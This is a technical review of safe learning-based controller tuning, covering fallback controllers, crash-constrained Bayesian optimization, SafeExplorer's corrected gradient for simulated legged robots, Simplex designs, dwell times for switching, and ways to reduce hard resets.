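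The review compared three tuning methods on a simulated grinding circuit. After 40 trials, Bayesian optimization had reached a cost of 0.290, close to the 0.287 it reached when allowed 1,000, while a reinforcement learning method was still at 0.984. The supervisor does not depend on how the learner chooses its proposals, so an engineer could combine the same trigger with Bayesian optimization and expose the plant to far fewer bad trials. Lakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their learner needs many trials. Two of them later proposed a different algorithm in *A Novel Entropy-Maximizing TD3-based Reinforcement Learning for Automatic PID Tuning* (Chowdhury and Lu, 2022). According to the review, it converges faster than the standard methods it builds on.

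For safety, van Niekerk and colleagues restrict the settings before tuning begins. They build a linear model of the plant from step tests, calculate how far each setting can move before the loop becomes unstable, and allow the tuner to choose only within those limits. They observed no unstable trials with any of the three methods. Restricting the settings in advance avoids the supervisor's main weakness, since unstable settings never run. However, it requires a model, and the limits are reliable only while the plant stays in the operating region where the model holds. The supervisor needs only a working default and a measurement of the error, so it could serve as a backup for trials where the model is wrong.

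*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers* (2021) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to tune a PID controller on physical equipment, two connected laboratory tanks. The paper points out that a PID controller is easy to start in a "safe" region of the settings. Starting there helps, but the learner can still leave that region during exploration. A test of the supervisor on similar equipment, with noisy measurements and a count of how often the trigger fired, would answer most of the questions the simulation leaves open.

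## Keeping the learner from returning to dangerous settings

Restoring the default ends a bad trial but does not change how the learner picks the next one. Suppose a learner for the small plant starts at the default, k = 1.0, and follows a fixed rule that raises k by 0.3 before each trial. It tries 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 and then 2.5, which drives x past the limit of 3 and fires the trigger. The controller goes back to k = 1.0 and the rule repeats the same five trials, so the plant fails 20 times in 100 trials.

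Noise makes the failures irregular but does not remove them. The noisy learner from the first section would keep picking an unstable k in about one trial in six, no matter how often the trigger had fired. Bayesian optimization calculates its next proposal from the recorded trials, so if a failed trial is not recorded, the optimizer proposes the same settings again, and the plant fails in the same way until somebody intervenes.

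Some information about the failure therefore has to reach the learner. The simplest choice is a bad score.

### Scoring the interrupted trial

The PID supervisor scores the whole trial, including the recovery. On the small plant, running ten steps with k = 2.5 gives a cost of 274. If the trigger restores k = 1.0 when |x| passes 3, the recorded cost is only 33. That is still far higher than the default's 1.04, so a learner that minimizes cost should avoid k = 2.5.

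Comparing two failures is less reliable. With k = 3.0 the plant goes from 1 to −1.8 and then to 3.24, so the trigger fires after two steps instead of five. The recorded cost is 15, less than half the cost of k = 2.5, although k = 3.0 is more unstable. A learner that compared only these two trials would raise k.

If the trigger is based on the running total, as in the PID supervisor, every interrupted trial scores worse than the threshold. But the scores of those trials are then close together. In that simulation, the trigger fired at about 3,000 and the worst supervised trial reached about 4,000, so a slightly unstable controller and a violently unstable one would get similar scores.

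The mixed score of 15 is correct for k = 3.0 if the supervisor stays in place after tuning. If the engineer removes the supervisor and runs the chosen settings alone, the score is wrong because it includes the supervisor's effect.

### What a large penalty does to good settings nearby

Another option is to give every failed trial the same high cost, regardless of what the plant did. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) report in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* that several earlier robot studies did this. The size of the cost matters, and they note that choosing it usually takes expert knowledge.

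Suppose the small plant now has a motor that shuts down if it has to push harder than 1.3. The plant starts at x = 1, so the first push has size k, and any k above 1.3 crashes it. The best setting, k = 1.2, is just below this limit. The learner may choose any k from 0.4 to 1.6. It has tried k = 0.8, which gave a cost of 1.19, and k = 1.6, which crashed.

Let the optimizer use a Gaussian process that predicts 1.19 wherever it has no data, and in which the correlation between the costs of two settings a distance d apart is exp(−2d²). The prediction for k = 1.2, halfway between the two trials, is then

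1.19 + 0.57 · (P − 1.19),

where P is the penalty for the crash. The true cost is 1.00. A penalty of 2 gives a prediction of 1.65, and a penalty of 10 gives 6.20. The model assumes that cost varies smoothly, so it spreads the penalty over the neighbouring settings, including the best one.

The penalty also distorts predictions for values of k below the successful trial. The smooth curve dips to −0.20 at k = 0.4 in order to pass through 1.19 at k = 0.8 and 10 at k = 1.6, but the cost is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. With either penalty, the lowest predicted cost is near k = 0.4. If the learner tries that setting next, the true cost is 2.75.

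With P = 2, the setting with the lowest predicted cost now moves to about k = 1.0, toward the best setting. With P = 10, it moves to about k = 0.75, and the predicted cost at k = 1.2 is still 5.1. This learner has found safe settings but stays well away from the best of them. Real optimizers also add a bonus for uncertainty and refit the correlation as data arrive, so a learner might recover eventually, but it would need more trials.

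A penalty can also be too small. If P were 1.1, a crash would look better than the successful trial at 0.8. An engineer who does not yet know what good and bad scores look like can easily set the penalty too large or too small.

Marco and colleagues tested three penalties on standard mathematical test functions: an upper bound on the cost, the cost of the first trial, and the worst cost so far. On every function, the share of safe trials differed by less than three percentage points between the three penalties. On the ten-dimensional function, it was between 50% and 53%. Half of that space was unsafe, so choosing settings at random would have given about the same share of safe trials.

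### Learning where the crashes are

The alternative is to leave crashes out of the performance model and learn the boundary between safe and unsafe settings separately. In the example, a cost model fitted only to k = 0.4 and k = 0.8 predicts a cost of 0.37 for k = 1.2. That prediction is far too low, but it still moves the learner in the right direction, and a second model of where crashes happen makes the learner less likely to return to k = 1.6.

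Engineers call a failure that yields no usable score a crash constraint. Stenger and colleagues treat crash constraints separately from safe and constrained Bayesian optimization, and complain that earlier reviews tended to overlook or conflate these variants. Safe methods try to avoid violations in every trial, while methods for crash constraints accept some crashes and try to learn from them.

The simplest crash model is a classifier trained on labels of success or failure. Marco and colleagues also use a measurement from successful trials. Their robot, a small quadruped called Solo, learns to jump as high as possible. High jumps draw a lot of current, and if the current is too high, the control boards shut down the motors and the robot crashes. The researchers know the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors after a successful jump, but have no measurement after a crash. They also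 don't know the current limit in advance.

Their model is a Gaussian process for this current, and it treats the two outcomes differently:

- After a successful jump, the model uses the measured current, which must lie below an unknown limit c.
- After a crash, it uses only the fact that the current would have been above c, and treats all values above c as equally likely.
- It estimates c along with its other parameters, and requires c to be higher than the current in any successful jump.

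For a new setting, the model predicts a current μ with uncertainty σ, and the probability of success is Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 112 amperes and σ = 5, a setting with a predicted current of 105 has about a 92% chance of success, and one with 115 has about 27%. The optimizer multiplies this probability by the improvement it expects over the best jump so far, so nobody has to choose a penalty. It can still choose a setting near the limit if the expected jump is high enough.

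On the test functions, this method kept 78%, 69% and 79% of its trials safe in ten, six and two dimensions, compared with roughly 52%, 64% and 70% for the penalty methods. It also found better solutions on average than any of them.

On the real robot, the optimizer tuned four gains over 50 jumps. Ten jumps failed in the region with the highest proportional gains, and the best jump, the 26th, was close to that region. The researchers repeated the best jump ten times, and it averaged 78.4 centimetres, against 65 for the best hand-tuned jump on the same robot. They report an improvement of about 34%, which is correct if height is measured from the robot's resting position of 25 centimetres, but the improvement is 21% if height is measured from the ground.

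The model's estimate of the current limit was 112.3 amperes, and the best jump drew 104.5. The estimate is uncertain because nobody tested it independently and the method tends to place the limit slightly above the highest successful measurement. After the 34th jump, the optimizer moved to safer settings, where the robot generally jumped lower. Learning the boundary separately did not prevent this, but the optimizer had already found the best jump by then.

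Ten crashes in 50 trials are acceptable for a light robot, but not for a person wearing a prosthesis. If the controller can return to default settings, the learner could record a trial as "failed" when the trigger for that return fires, rather than waiting for a crash. Leaving the recovery out of the score would avoid mixing the performance of the tested settings with that of the defaults, and the early return would spare the machine some damage.

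### Crashes that a person reports

Sometimes even successful trials have no score, because only a person can judge the result. In CrashPBO, a method by Menn and colleagues, the user reports which of two trials was better and whether either one crashed. The method then adds artificial comparisons to the data that rank every crashed trial below every successful one. With 12 successful trials and 3 crashes, it adds 36 comparisons. These show only that a crash is worse, not by how much, so the user doesn't have to choose a penalty.

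On synthetic functions where about half the settings counted as crashes, the crash reports reduced the average crash rate from 30% to 11% and slightly improved performance. This was the best case, in which the user compared each new trial with the best one so far. When the user compared two new trials each time, the rate fell from 18% to 12%.

The pendulum experiment mentioned earlier gives weaker evidence because each method was run only once. CrashPBO failed in 4 of 20 trials, while the same optimizer without crash reports failed in 8. With a five-gram weight added to the pendulum, CrashPBO failed 6 times and the other optimizer 8 times.

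Users may also report a crash when they dislike a result. Of the eight crashes reported for the pendulum without the weight, four were successful swing-ups that the user found too aggressive. On a self-balancing robot, three reports were about turning too slowly. This is convenient for personal tuning, but an engineer could not reuse the data as a map of unsafe settings, because some reports reflect the user's taste rather than danger.

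### Who gets the credit after a takeover

The learners described so far all choose settings once per trial and wait for the result. Many reinforcement learning controllers instead choose an action at every time step, and a fallback may take over in the middle of a trial. The record then contains actions from two controllers, so the algorithm needs a rule for which actions to learn from.

Suppose the small plant is at x = −3.71. With k = 2.5, the learner would push with 9.28 and send the plant to +4.83. The default pushes with 3.71 instead, which moves the plant to −0.74. If the record pairs the learner's proposed push with the actual result, a dangerous action appears to have worked. If it pairs the default's push with the result, the record is accurate, but an algorithm that treats this push as the learner's own choice will calculate the wrong update.

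The error matters most for on-policy algorithms, which improve a policy using only data from that policy. A common remedy is to reweight each action by the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the fallback's. But a deterministic fallback, such as a fixed set of gains, always chooses the same action in a given state, so it has no probability density to divide by and the weight is undefined.

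### SafeExplorer's corrected gradient

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for simulated walking robots. Its fallback is a neural network trained beforehand to keep the robot upright. The network chooses an action from the robot's state at every step instead of restoring default gains, but like those gains, it stays fixed while the learner trains. It takes over when the robot's height and tilt are too far from an upright pose, and returns control to the learner when they are close enough again. The permitted distance grows during training.

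The correction follows from writing out the probability of a whole trial. This is a product of four things: the starting state, the learner's choices, the fallback's choices and the physics of the robot. Only the learner's choices depend on the parameters θ that training adjusts. When one differentiates with respect to θ, the other factors contribute nothing, and the gradient is the average over trials of

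R · Σ ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the learner chooses action a in state s, and the sum runs only over the steps on which the learner was in control. R is the total reward for the trial, including what happened during recovery. An action that led to a takeover therefore still gets the blame, but the learner gets no credit for the fallback's actions.

The result holds only for the learner and the fallback working together. It also requires the takeover to depend only on the state. If a supervisor inspects each proposed action and blocks the bad ones, the chance of a takeover depends on θ, and the derivation fails.

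SafeExplorer also gives no reward for recovery steps and directly calculates the value of a state at takeover. If recovery takes n steps, that value is 0.99ⁿ times the estimated value of the state where the learner resumes. A five-step recovery therefore reduces the future reward by about 5%, and a 159-step recovery reduces it by about 80%.

The other change is an outcome gate, which excludes failed recoveries from the learner's training. The corrected gradient ignores the steps under the fallback, so it doesn't train the learner to act in those states. SafeExplorer therefore also trains the learner to imitate the fallback's actions, but only from recoveries that didn't end in a fall.

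### Results on three robots

The comparison with plain training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that SafeExplorer builds on. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The fall counts for PPO and SafeExplorer are averages over ten runs. The fall count for training the fallback comes from the single run that produced it, and the failure rates come from one representative SafeExplorer run per robot.

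| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the fallback | Recoveries that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 0.2% |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 8.7% |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 3.0% |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21, with rewards that matched or exceeded those of PPO. Training the fallback also causes falls, however, and counting them lowers the factors to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. Daneshmand and colleagues report both sets of figures and point out that many training runs can share one fallback. If 40 runs shared one, the factors would be 200, 29 and 18.

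The factor of 255 also varies between batches of runs. In a second batch of ten runs with the same settings, HalfCheetah fell 33 times on average, which would more than halve the factor. Growing the safe region also made a large difference on HalfCheetah, which fell at least 1,400 times with every constant size tested. But on Go1, a constant region of half the maximum size led to 390 falls, fewer than with the growing region, for about the same reward.

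In Ant, the fallback is unreliable, and the learner can draw the wrong lessons from it. The researchers rebuilt two earlier methods, including Recovery RL, with the same fallback and trigger, but recorded the learner's proposed action. These versions fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times, more than PPO with no fallback. The learner kept returning to states where recovery failed and never learned to avoid them.

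Most of SafeExplorer's advantage on Ant comes from the outcome gate. With the corrected gradient and the calculated values but no gate, Ant fell about 35,000 times, nearly as often as with PPO. With the uncorrected gradient and no gate, it fell about 4,500 times. So the correction alone did not reduce falls on Ant, probably because it discards so much of the data. Gated imitation without the correction also failed, with about 25,000 falls on Ant and 102,000 on Go1. With the correction and the gate but not the calculated values, Ant fell 662 times and Go1 fell 626 times, about as rarely as with the full method.

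The gate may also have trained the learner to stay where the fallback works. In one run with the gate, the fallback rescued Ant in 91% of takeovers, compared with 70% in one run without it. The run without the gate also had twice as many takeovers.

With the fallback switched off after training, HalfCheetah did not fall and Ant fell about once in eight episodes. Go1 fell in roughly two out of five episodes, so it still needed its fallback. All of this was in simulation. Eight million steps on HalfCheetah would take about 111 hours on a physical robot.

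### When the fallback is too weak

Daneshmand and colleagues used a fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, to test how good a fallback must be. They collected 200 states from which the robot would almost certainly fall without help, and measured how often each of three fallbacks saved it. They then trained the learner with each fallback, using the same trigger.

| Fallback | Rescues in the test | Falls in training | Reward |
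|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | – | 37,954 | 848 |
| Best | 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Second | 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Third | 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best fallback cut falls by three quarters but also reduced the reward by a quarter. The other two led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO training, and the robot learned almost nothing. A fallback that saved the robot in 72% of near-certain falls still made falls more frequent, because the trigger also gave it control in states from which the learner might have recovered alone. The robot fell about every 67 steps, compared with every 211 under PPO, and each fall started a new episode in which the same thing could happen.

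The rescue test is quick and doesn't require training the learner. It predicted which fallback would work, but the reward each fallback had earned in its own training did not. An engineer could test a fixed default the same way, by starting it from states where the trigger is likely to fire. However, three fallbacks on one robot are too few to show where between 72% and 97% the danger begins.

### Retraining while the fallback is in control

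In SafeExplorer, the learner trains on what happened before and during a takeover. A learner can also train on the actions it would have taken. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) builds on an older safety design, Simplex, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A decision module checks each action of the high-performance controller. If the action would take the plant out of the recoverable region within one time step, the verified controller takes over. In the traditional design, it then stays in control permanently.

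Phan and colleagues use a neural network as the high-performance controller and retrain it during the takeover. At each time step, the network proposes an action that the plant does not carry out, and a simulation calculates where that action would have led. If the plant would have left the recoverable region, the network receives a large penalty. Otherwise, it receives the normal reward. They found that retraining worked better when they kept the samples from the original training and added random variation to the proposed actions. The variation is harmless because the verified controller is running the plant.

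They never train the network on the verified controller's actions, and an experiment with a simulated inverted pendulum supports this choice. They trained two networks with each of two learning algorithms, one on the safe actions that replaced its bad ones and the other on its own bad actions with a penalty attached. They then tested every network from 1,000 starting states. The networks trained on replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every test, and the networks trained with penalties never did.

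This result is consistent with SafeExplorer's successful use of imitation, because SafeExplorer also lowers the value of the actions that led to a takeover. In the pendulum experiment, the replacement erased the bad action from the data, so the network never learned that it was bad.

The network regains control when a simulation shows that it would not trigger another takeover within a chosen number of steps, or when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. On the small plant, neither check would be enough without retraining. If k = 2.5 has brought x to 2.86, the next step would pass 3, so the default takes over and brings x to 0.57. With k still at 2.5, the plant would then need seven steps to pass 3, so a four-step simulation would not detect the problem. After one more step under the default, x is 0.11 and the plant would need 13 steps, so a longer recovery makes both checks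 easier to pass even though the controller has not changed.

The method also needs a model that can predict the plant's behavior one time step ahead. The equations for a pendulum are well known, but nobody has equations for a person learning to walk on a new knee.

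## Resets and recovery runs: how many are needed

A learner usually can't explore while the default settings are in control, so an engineer will want to know how much time to set aside for recovery. The answer depends on which of four numbers the question is about:

- how many time steps the plant needs to settle under the default
- how many whole runs it should complete under the default before exploration resumes
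- how many runs the engineer needs to measure the default's performance again
- how many hard resets a person has to carry out.

The number of resets and the number of recovery runs can differ widely within one session. For example, a wobbling quadcopter may settle in a second and then fly a whole round on the default settings for a new measurement, without anyone touching it.

### How long the plant takes to settle

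Suppose the default multiplies the distance from the target by a factor r at every step, with r between 0 and 1. A plant that starts at distance D is at distance D·rⁿ after n steps. To bring it within a tolerance d, the default needs

n ≥ ln(D/d) / ln(1/r)

steps.

On the small plant, r is 1.2 − k for any k between 0.2 and 1.2. Suppose k = 2.5 has driven x to 4.83 before the default takes over, and the plant counts as settled when |x| is at most 0.1. With a default of k = 1.0, r is 0.2 and the formula gives 2.4, so recovery takes 3 steps. With k = 0.4, which is also stable, r is 0.8 and the formula gives 17.4, so recovery takes 18 steps, six times as long.

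The size of the failure matters less because the number of recovery steps grows with its logarithm. If x had reached 9.66, twice as far, recovery would still take 3 steps with k = 1.0, and 21 instead of 18 with k = 0.4.

For plants with several variables, the formula can give far too few steps. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) uses an example with two variables. Without any control, each step multiplies both variables by 0.8 and adds the old value of the second to the first. The plant settles by itself, so the default is to do nothing. If the default takes over when the first variable is 0 and the second is 10, the distance from the target first roughly doubles, to about 21. It falls below 10 only at the thirteenth step and below 0.5 at the thirtieth. The formula with r = 0.8 gives 14 steps for the fall from 10 to 0.5.

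Some plants also recover slowly whatever the default does. One of Phan and colleagues' test cases is a simulated artificial pancreas, which can give a patient insulin but can't remove it. The default switches off the pump, which is the strongest possible response to an overdose, and the speed of recovery then depends on the patient's body.

Random disturbances make it harder to tell when recovery is complete. If a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 hits the small plant at every step, x never stays at zero. In the long run, x is within 0.1 of zero about two thirds of the time with k = 1.0 and less than half the time with k = 0.4. One reading inside the tolerance is weak evidence of recovery, so a sensible rule requires x to stay inside it for a while.

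The definition of recovery also matters. In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) push simulated humanoid robots as the robots perform recorded movements. They note that a robot can stay upright until a short cutoff but remain permanently behind the movement it should be following. For one of the two robots, they therefore count a recovery only if the robot finishes the movement and its tracking error stays below 0.083 over the last 100 control steps. Without a push, the largest error over those steps was 0.033. A learner that resumes after a looser test may start its next trial before the plant has recovered.

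### When one run under the default is not enough

If a trial on the small plant lasts ten steps, a 3-step recovery fits into one run, but an 18-step recovery needs two. The PID supervisor of Lakhani and colleagues leaves only the rest of the current trial for recovery. If its trigger fires at second 190 of a 200-second trial, ten seconds remain, which equals the delay before the output responds to the valve. On a real process, the next trial would then begin with the plant still disturbed, unless a full run under the default settings came first.

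An engineer may also need extra runs to measure the default's score, because a trigger or safety threshold often depends on it. If scores from repeated runs of the default have a standard deviation of 10%, the average of n runs has a standard error of 10%/√n, so estimating the score to within 5% with 95% confidence takes 16 runs. If the standard deviation is 1.6%, a single run is accurate to about 3% with the same confidence.

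When the plant changes, for example because a valve wears, a battery runs down or a person wearing a prosthesis gets tired, old measurements of the default's performance become useless. Averaging more of the old runs doesn't help. The engineer has to notice the change and measure the default again.

### Event-Triggered SafeOpt

Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, automate both steps. They start from SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimization that tries only settings its model predicts to be safe. SafeOpt assumes that the plant stays the same, so after a change its model may still classify settings as safe when they would now crash the quadcopter.

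Event-Triggered SafeOpt therefore checks every result against the model's prediction. A trial is one round of flight, and its score J depends on how close the quadcopter came to a series of waypoints. The researchers scale the scores so that the default gets about −1, and higher is better. If the model predicted μ for the settings just flown, the trigger fires when

|J − μ| > √ρ · (0.75σ + 0.25σₙ).

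Here σ is the model's uncertainty about those settings, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, which the researchers set to 0.016. The factor ρ makes the trigger more tolerant as more rounds pass, because a long series of rounds is more likely to contain an unusual result by chance. It is

ρ = 2 ln(2cₜ/δ),

where t is the number of rounds since the last reset and δ is a small probability that the user chooses. The numbers cₜ must satisfy 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + … = 1, and a common choice is cₜ = π²t²/6.

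The formula comes from a bound that results should rarely exceed if the plant does not change. In the original bound, both weights are 1. Holzapfel and colleagues lowered them to 0.75 and 0.25 because the original bound would have missed some changes in later rounds, but the lower weights make false alarms more likely.

With δ = 0.1 and t = 10, √ρ is about 4. If the model's uncertainty is low, with σ = 0.02, the trigger fires when the score differs from the prediction by 0.08, about 8% of the default's score. If σ is 0.1, the difference has to be 0.32. The trigger is much less sensitive during exploration because the learner deliberately picks settings with uncertain predictions. The formula uses the absolute difference, so a result much better than predicted also causes a reset.

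The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Fly one round with the default and calculate a safety threshold from its score.
2. For a fixed number of learning rounds, let SafeOpt choose the settings.
3. When the learning rounds are used up, keep flying with the settings that have the highest predicted score among those the model considers safe.
4. Check the trigger after every round, during learning and afterwards.
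5. If the trigger fires, delete all the data except the latest result and fly one round with the default. Calculate a new threshold from this round and go back to step 2 with a full budget of learning rounds.

The learner keeps the latest result because it contradicts the old model, so it presumably describes the changed plant. The new threshold is −1 − 2 × 0.016 − 0.2 = −1.232, which lets the learner use settings that score roughly 23% worse than the default. One round is enough to set this threshold because the margin of 0.2 is more than twelve times the noise, but it would not be enough on a plant with much noisier scores.

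Unlike the PID supervisor, this trigger can't interrupt a trial, because it needs the score of a complete round. The quadcopter therefore has to survive at least one round after the change, under settings chosen for the old plant. A later section discusses that assumption.

### Crashes in simulation and on hardware

The researchers tuned four gains of the position controller on a Crazyflie 2.1, a small research quadcopter. Each gain could range from 0 to 10, and many combinations in that range were unstable. The default gains were those in the quadcopter's firmware (0.4, 1.25, 0.05 and 0.05). The researchers compared the new method with two versions of SafeOpt, one that stopped exploring after the same number of learning rounds and one that explored without limit.

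Each simulated run lasted 60 rounds, with 15 learning rounds, and the plant or its task changed after learning had ended. In one experiment, the flight path changed from a figure eight to an hourglass shape. This hardly affected the scores, so the trigger did not fire and the method did not have to learn again. In another, the new path was a figure eight with changes in altitude. The trigger fired, and the method then found better settings than either version of SafeOpt.

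The third experiment reduced the gains of the attitude controller, which keeps the quadcopter at the right tilt, to 65% of their normal values. SafeOpt with unlimited exploration crashed in all 50 runs because it continued to explore settings that had been safe before the change. The new method never crashed. Neither did SafeOpt with limited exploration, which had settled on good settings before the change and kept them. Stopping exploration would therefore have been enough to prevent crashes in this experiment, but the reset led to better performance afterwards.

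On the real quadcopter, the researchers reduced the attitude gains further, to 40%. Each version of SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs, and the new method crashed in none. This time, ending the exploration early did not prevent crashes. But ten runs per method is a small sample. If all three methods had the same risk, all four crashes would fall in the two SafeOpt groups about 18% of the time by chance. The new method's results are also compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

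Holzapfel and colleagues report that the settings from one hardware round also affected the next, and that a pause between rounds reduced this effect but did not remove it. They don't explain what carried over, but it might have been leftover motion or error accumulated in the controller's integral term.

Carry-over from the previous round could matter for the reset, because the quadcopter flies the default settings right after the settings that triggered it, and the new safety threshold depends on that one round. If the carry-over makes the default look 10% worse than it is, the threshold also becomes about 10% more lenient. An extra unscored round at the default settings would give the quadcopter time to settle before the measurement.

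The battery limited the hardware runs to 20 rounds, with 9 for learning, or to 16 rounds, with 7 for learning, when the altitude changed. In the longer runs, a reset takes one round under the default settings and up to nine more for learning, so most of those rounds can go to relearning. If the plant changed every eight rounds, the learner would never finish relearning.

### When to hand control back

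A default that takes over mid-run needs a rule for returning control. The simplest rule is to hold the default for a fixed minimum time, called the dwell time. Lu and Mo apply the default for t consecutive steps whenever the distance from the target reaches a threshold. They tested this on their two-variable plant with a threshold of 10 and a controller that was still learning. In the simulated run they show, the plant became unstable without a default. With t = 1, its distance from the target hovered around the threshold, and with t = 30 the plant settled after a single takeover.

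They also prove that the long-run average cost stays finite for any dwell time t, even if the learned controller is unstable. In their scheme, the dwell time therefore serves to prevent repeated switching between the two controllers at the threshold, not to prevent a runaway. The drawback of a long dwell time is that a random disturbance can fire the trigger when the learned controller is good, and the default then stays in control for t steps unnecessarily.

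Lu and Mo let both the threshold and the dwell time grow with the logarithm of elapsed time, so that false alarms become rarer as the learner improves. In their simulation of a chemical process, this schedule gives a dwell time of 6 steps at step 1,000 and 13 at step 1,000,000.

*Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022) keeps the dwell time but changes the trigger, which fires when the learned controller's action differs too much from the default's. On the small plant, with a default of k = 1.0 and a permitted difference of 4.5, the trigger would fire at |x| = 3 for k = 2.5 and at |x| = 22.5 for k = 1.2. Good settings close to the default therefore cause fewer unnecessary recoveries, but x can grow much larger before the default takes over.

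Switching too fast can be dangerous even when both controllers are stable. For example, suppose a plant has two variables, a and b. Controller P halves both at each step and adds twice the old b to a. Controller Q also halves both, but adds twice the old a to b. Either controller settles the plant if it runs alone. If they alternate at every step, the distance from the target grows about 4.5-fold every two steps. If each controller runs for four steps before switching, the distance still grows slightly, but with five steps the plant settles.

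Calculating such a minimum normally requires a full model of the plant. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, instead estimate the minimum from data while the plant runs. They compare the problem to a doctor changing a patient's treatment before the previous one has had time to work.

#### A dwell time on a delivery robot

A dwell time long enough for the worst case can remove most of what the learner gained. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a delivery robot within one metre of its path. Their default controller steers towards a point one metre ahead at up to 0.5 metres per second. They simulated it from 11,907 starting positions on 100 random paths and measured how long the robot took to get within 10 centimetres of the path and stay there for 1.5 seconds. Among the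 starting positions from which they allow the default to take over, the longest time was 12.45 seconds, so the default keeps control for at least that long after every takeover.

On a simulated square track, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 metres per second but strayed up to 1.38 metres from the path. With the default as a backup, the largest deviation was 0.71 metres, but the average speed fell to 0.49 metres per second, the same as for the default alone. The dwell time of 12.45 seconds probably explains much of the lost speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot travels about 6 metres in that time, and the track has a corner every 7.5 to 10 metres. On a gently curved track, the learned controller lost almost no speed when it had the backup.

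The longest recovery time in the simulations was 12.45 seconds, but the true maximum may be longer because the simulations did not include every case. A deliberately undertrained controller with the same backup strayed 0.94 metres from the path, although the simulations had predicted at most 0.68. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the simulations did not cover.

In a follow-up, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give the robot several defaults and let it switch between them during a recovery, for example to shorten it. They calculate beforehand which states each default can recover from and how long it may take. The switching decision then takes 0.028 milliseconds on average.

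#### Waiting for a better state

The default can keep control until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary, rather than for a fixed time. Phan and colleagues apply this rule to a simulated rover that drives around obstacles. At full speed, the default takes over when the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of the nearest obstacle. It gives control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The 0.4-metre gap is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed.

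The rover can brake to a stop in half a second, but recovery takes much longer because the default then has to turn and drive to open space. In the 456 of 10,000 runs where the default took over, it was in control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds.

A gap doesn't help if the learner immediately drives back towards the same danger. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot whose target lies straight behind an obstacle. The task policy drives towards the target and the recovery policy drives away from the obstacle, so the robot moves back and forth. They found that this can happen even with fully trained policies. They address this by giving the learner an extra reward for acting like the recovery policy when the risk is high.

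Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, compared fixed and state-based rules, though without default settings. Neural networks controlled simulated robot arms using camera images and written instructions. When a detector predicts that the attempt will fail, the arm retraces its recent movement and the network tries again. The retreat lasts 50 steps under the fixed rule, while the state-based rule ends it after 50 to 150 steps, once the predicted probability of failure has dropped below 20%. The trigger then stays off for a while to prevent another immediate retreat.

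Neither the state-based retreat nor the fixed retreat was always better. With one network, the state-based retreat raised the success rate on long tasks from 61.0% to 68.4% and the fixed retreat raised it to 66.2%, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. With a stronger network and a sensitive trigger, the fixed retreat raised the success rate from 94.7% to 95.6%, while the state-based retreat lowered it to 92.8%. The researchers suspect that the longer retreats used up too much of the time allowed for the task. Varying the limit on retreats per attempt between one and five made no clear difference.

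An engineer who knows how long the default needs can time the trigger accordingly. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) considers plants that must return to a given region at regular intervals. The default has a guaranteed return time and takes over only when the time left equals it. If a plant must return within 60 seconds and the default needs at most 18, another controller can run for the first 42. A faster default would leave more time for exploration.

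### Takeovers that are final

Some safety systems never hand control back after taking over. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, study a simulated six-rotor aircraft whose recovery controller cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. This ends the flight and somebody has to collect the aircraft, so every takeover leads to a hard reset, even if a false alarm caused it.

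This makes the trigger harder to learn by trial and error. A learner that chooses at random on 1% of steps, and opens the parachute on half of those, would open it in 99% of 1,000-step flights and so would rarely complete one. Lazarus and colleagues point out this problem and conclude that ordinary random exploration is not viable here. They also penalize the learner for opening the parachute, and the size of the penalty sets the trade-off between false alarms and leaving the permitted area.

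The original Simplex design, on which the rover's controller builds, lies between these extremes. According to Phan and colleagues, it disabled the high-performance controller after an unsafe action until someone manually re-enabled it. The plant kept running, so the person only had to make a decision, not repair or move anything. This may suit a plant where takeovers are rare and each one deserves an investigation, but not a learner that fails every few trials.

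### Reducing hard resets

A person's time is often the most expensive part of an experiment, so several researchers have tried to make the machine return to its starting state by itself. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to do the task and another to undo it. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards, and it takes over if the estimate is too low. The method uses a hard reset only when the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

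In one simulated task, a robot arm pushes a puck, which it can knock out of reach. With one recovery attempt allowed, the method needed 64% fewer hard resets than the usual practice of resetting after every trial. Allowing four attempts cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, for a total reduction of about 86%, but performance fell by up to a quarter. In another task, where a two-legged runner could fall off a cliff, additional attempts brought hard resets close to zero without reducing performance.

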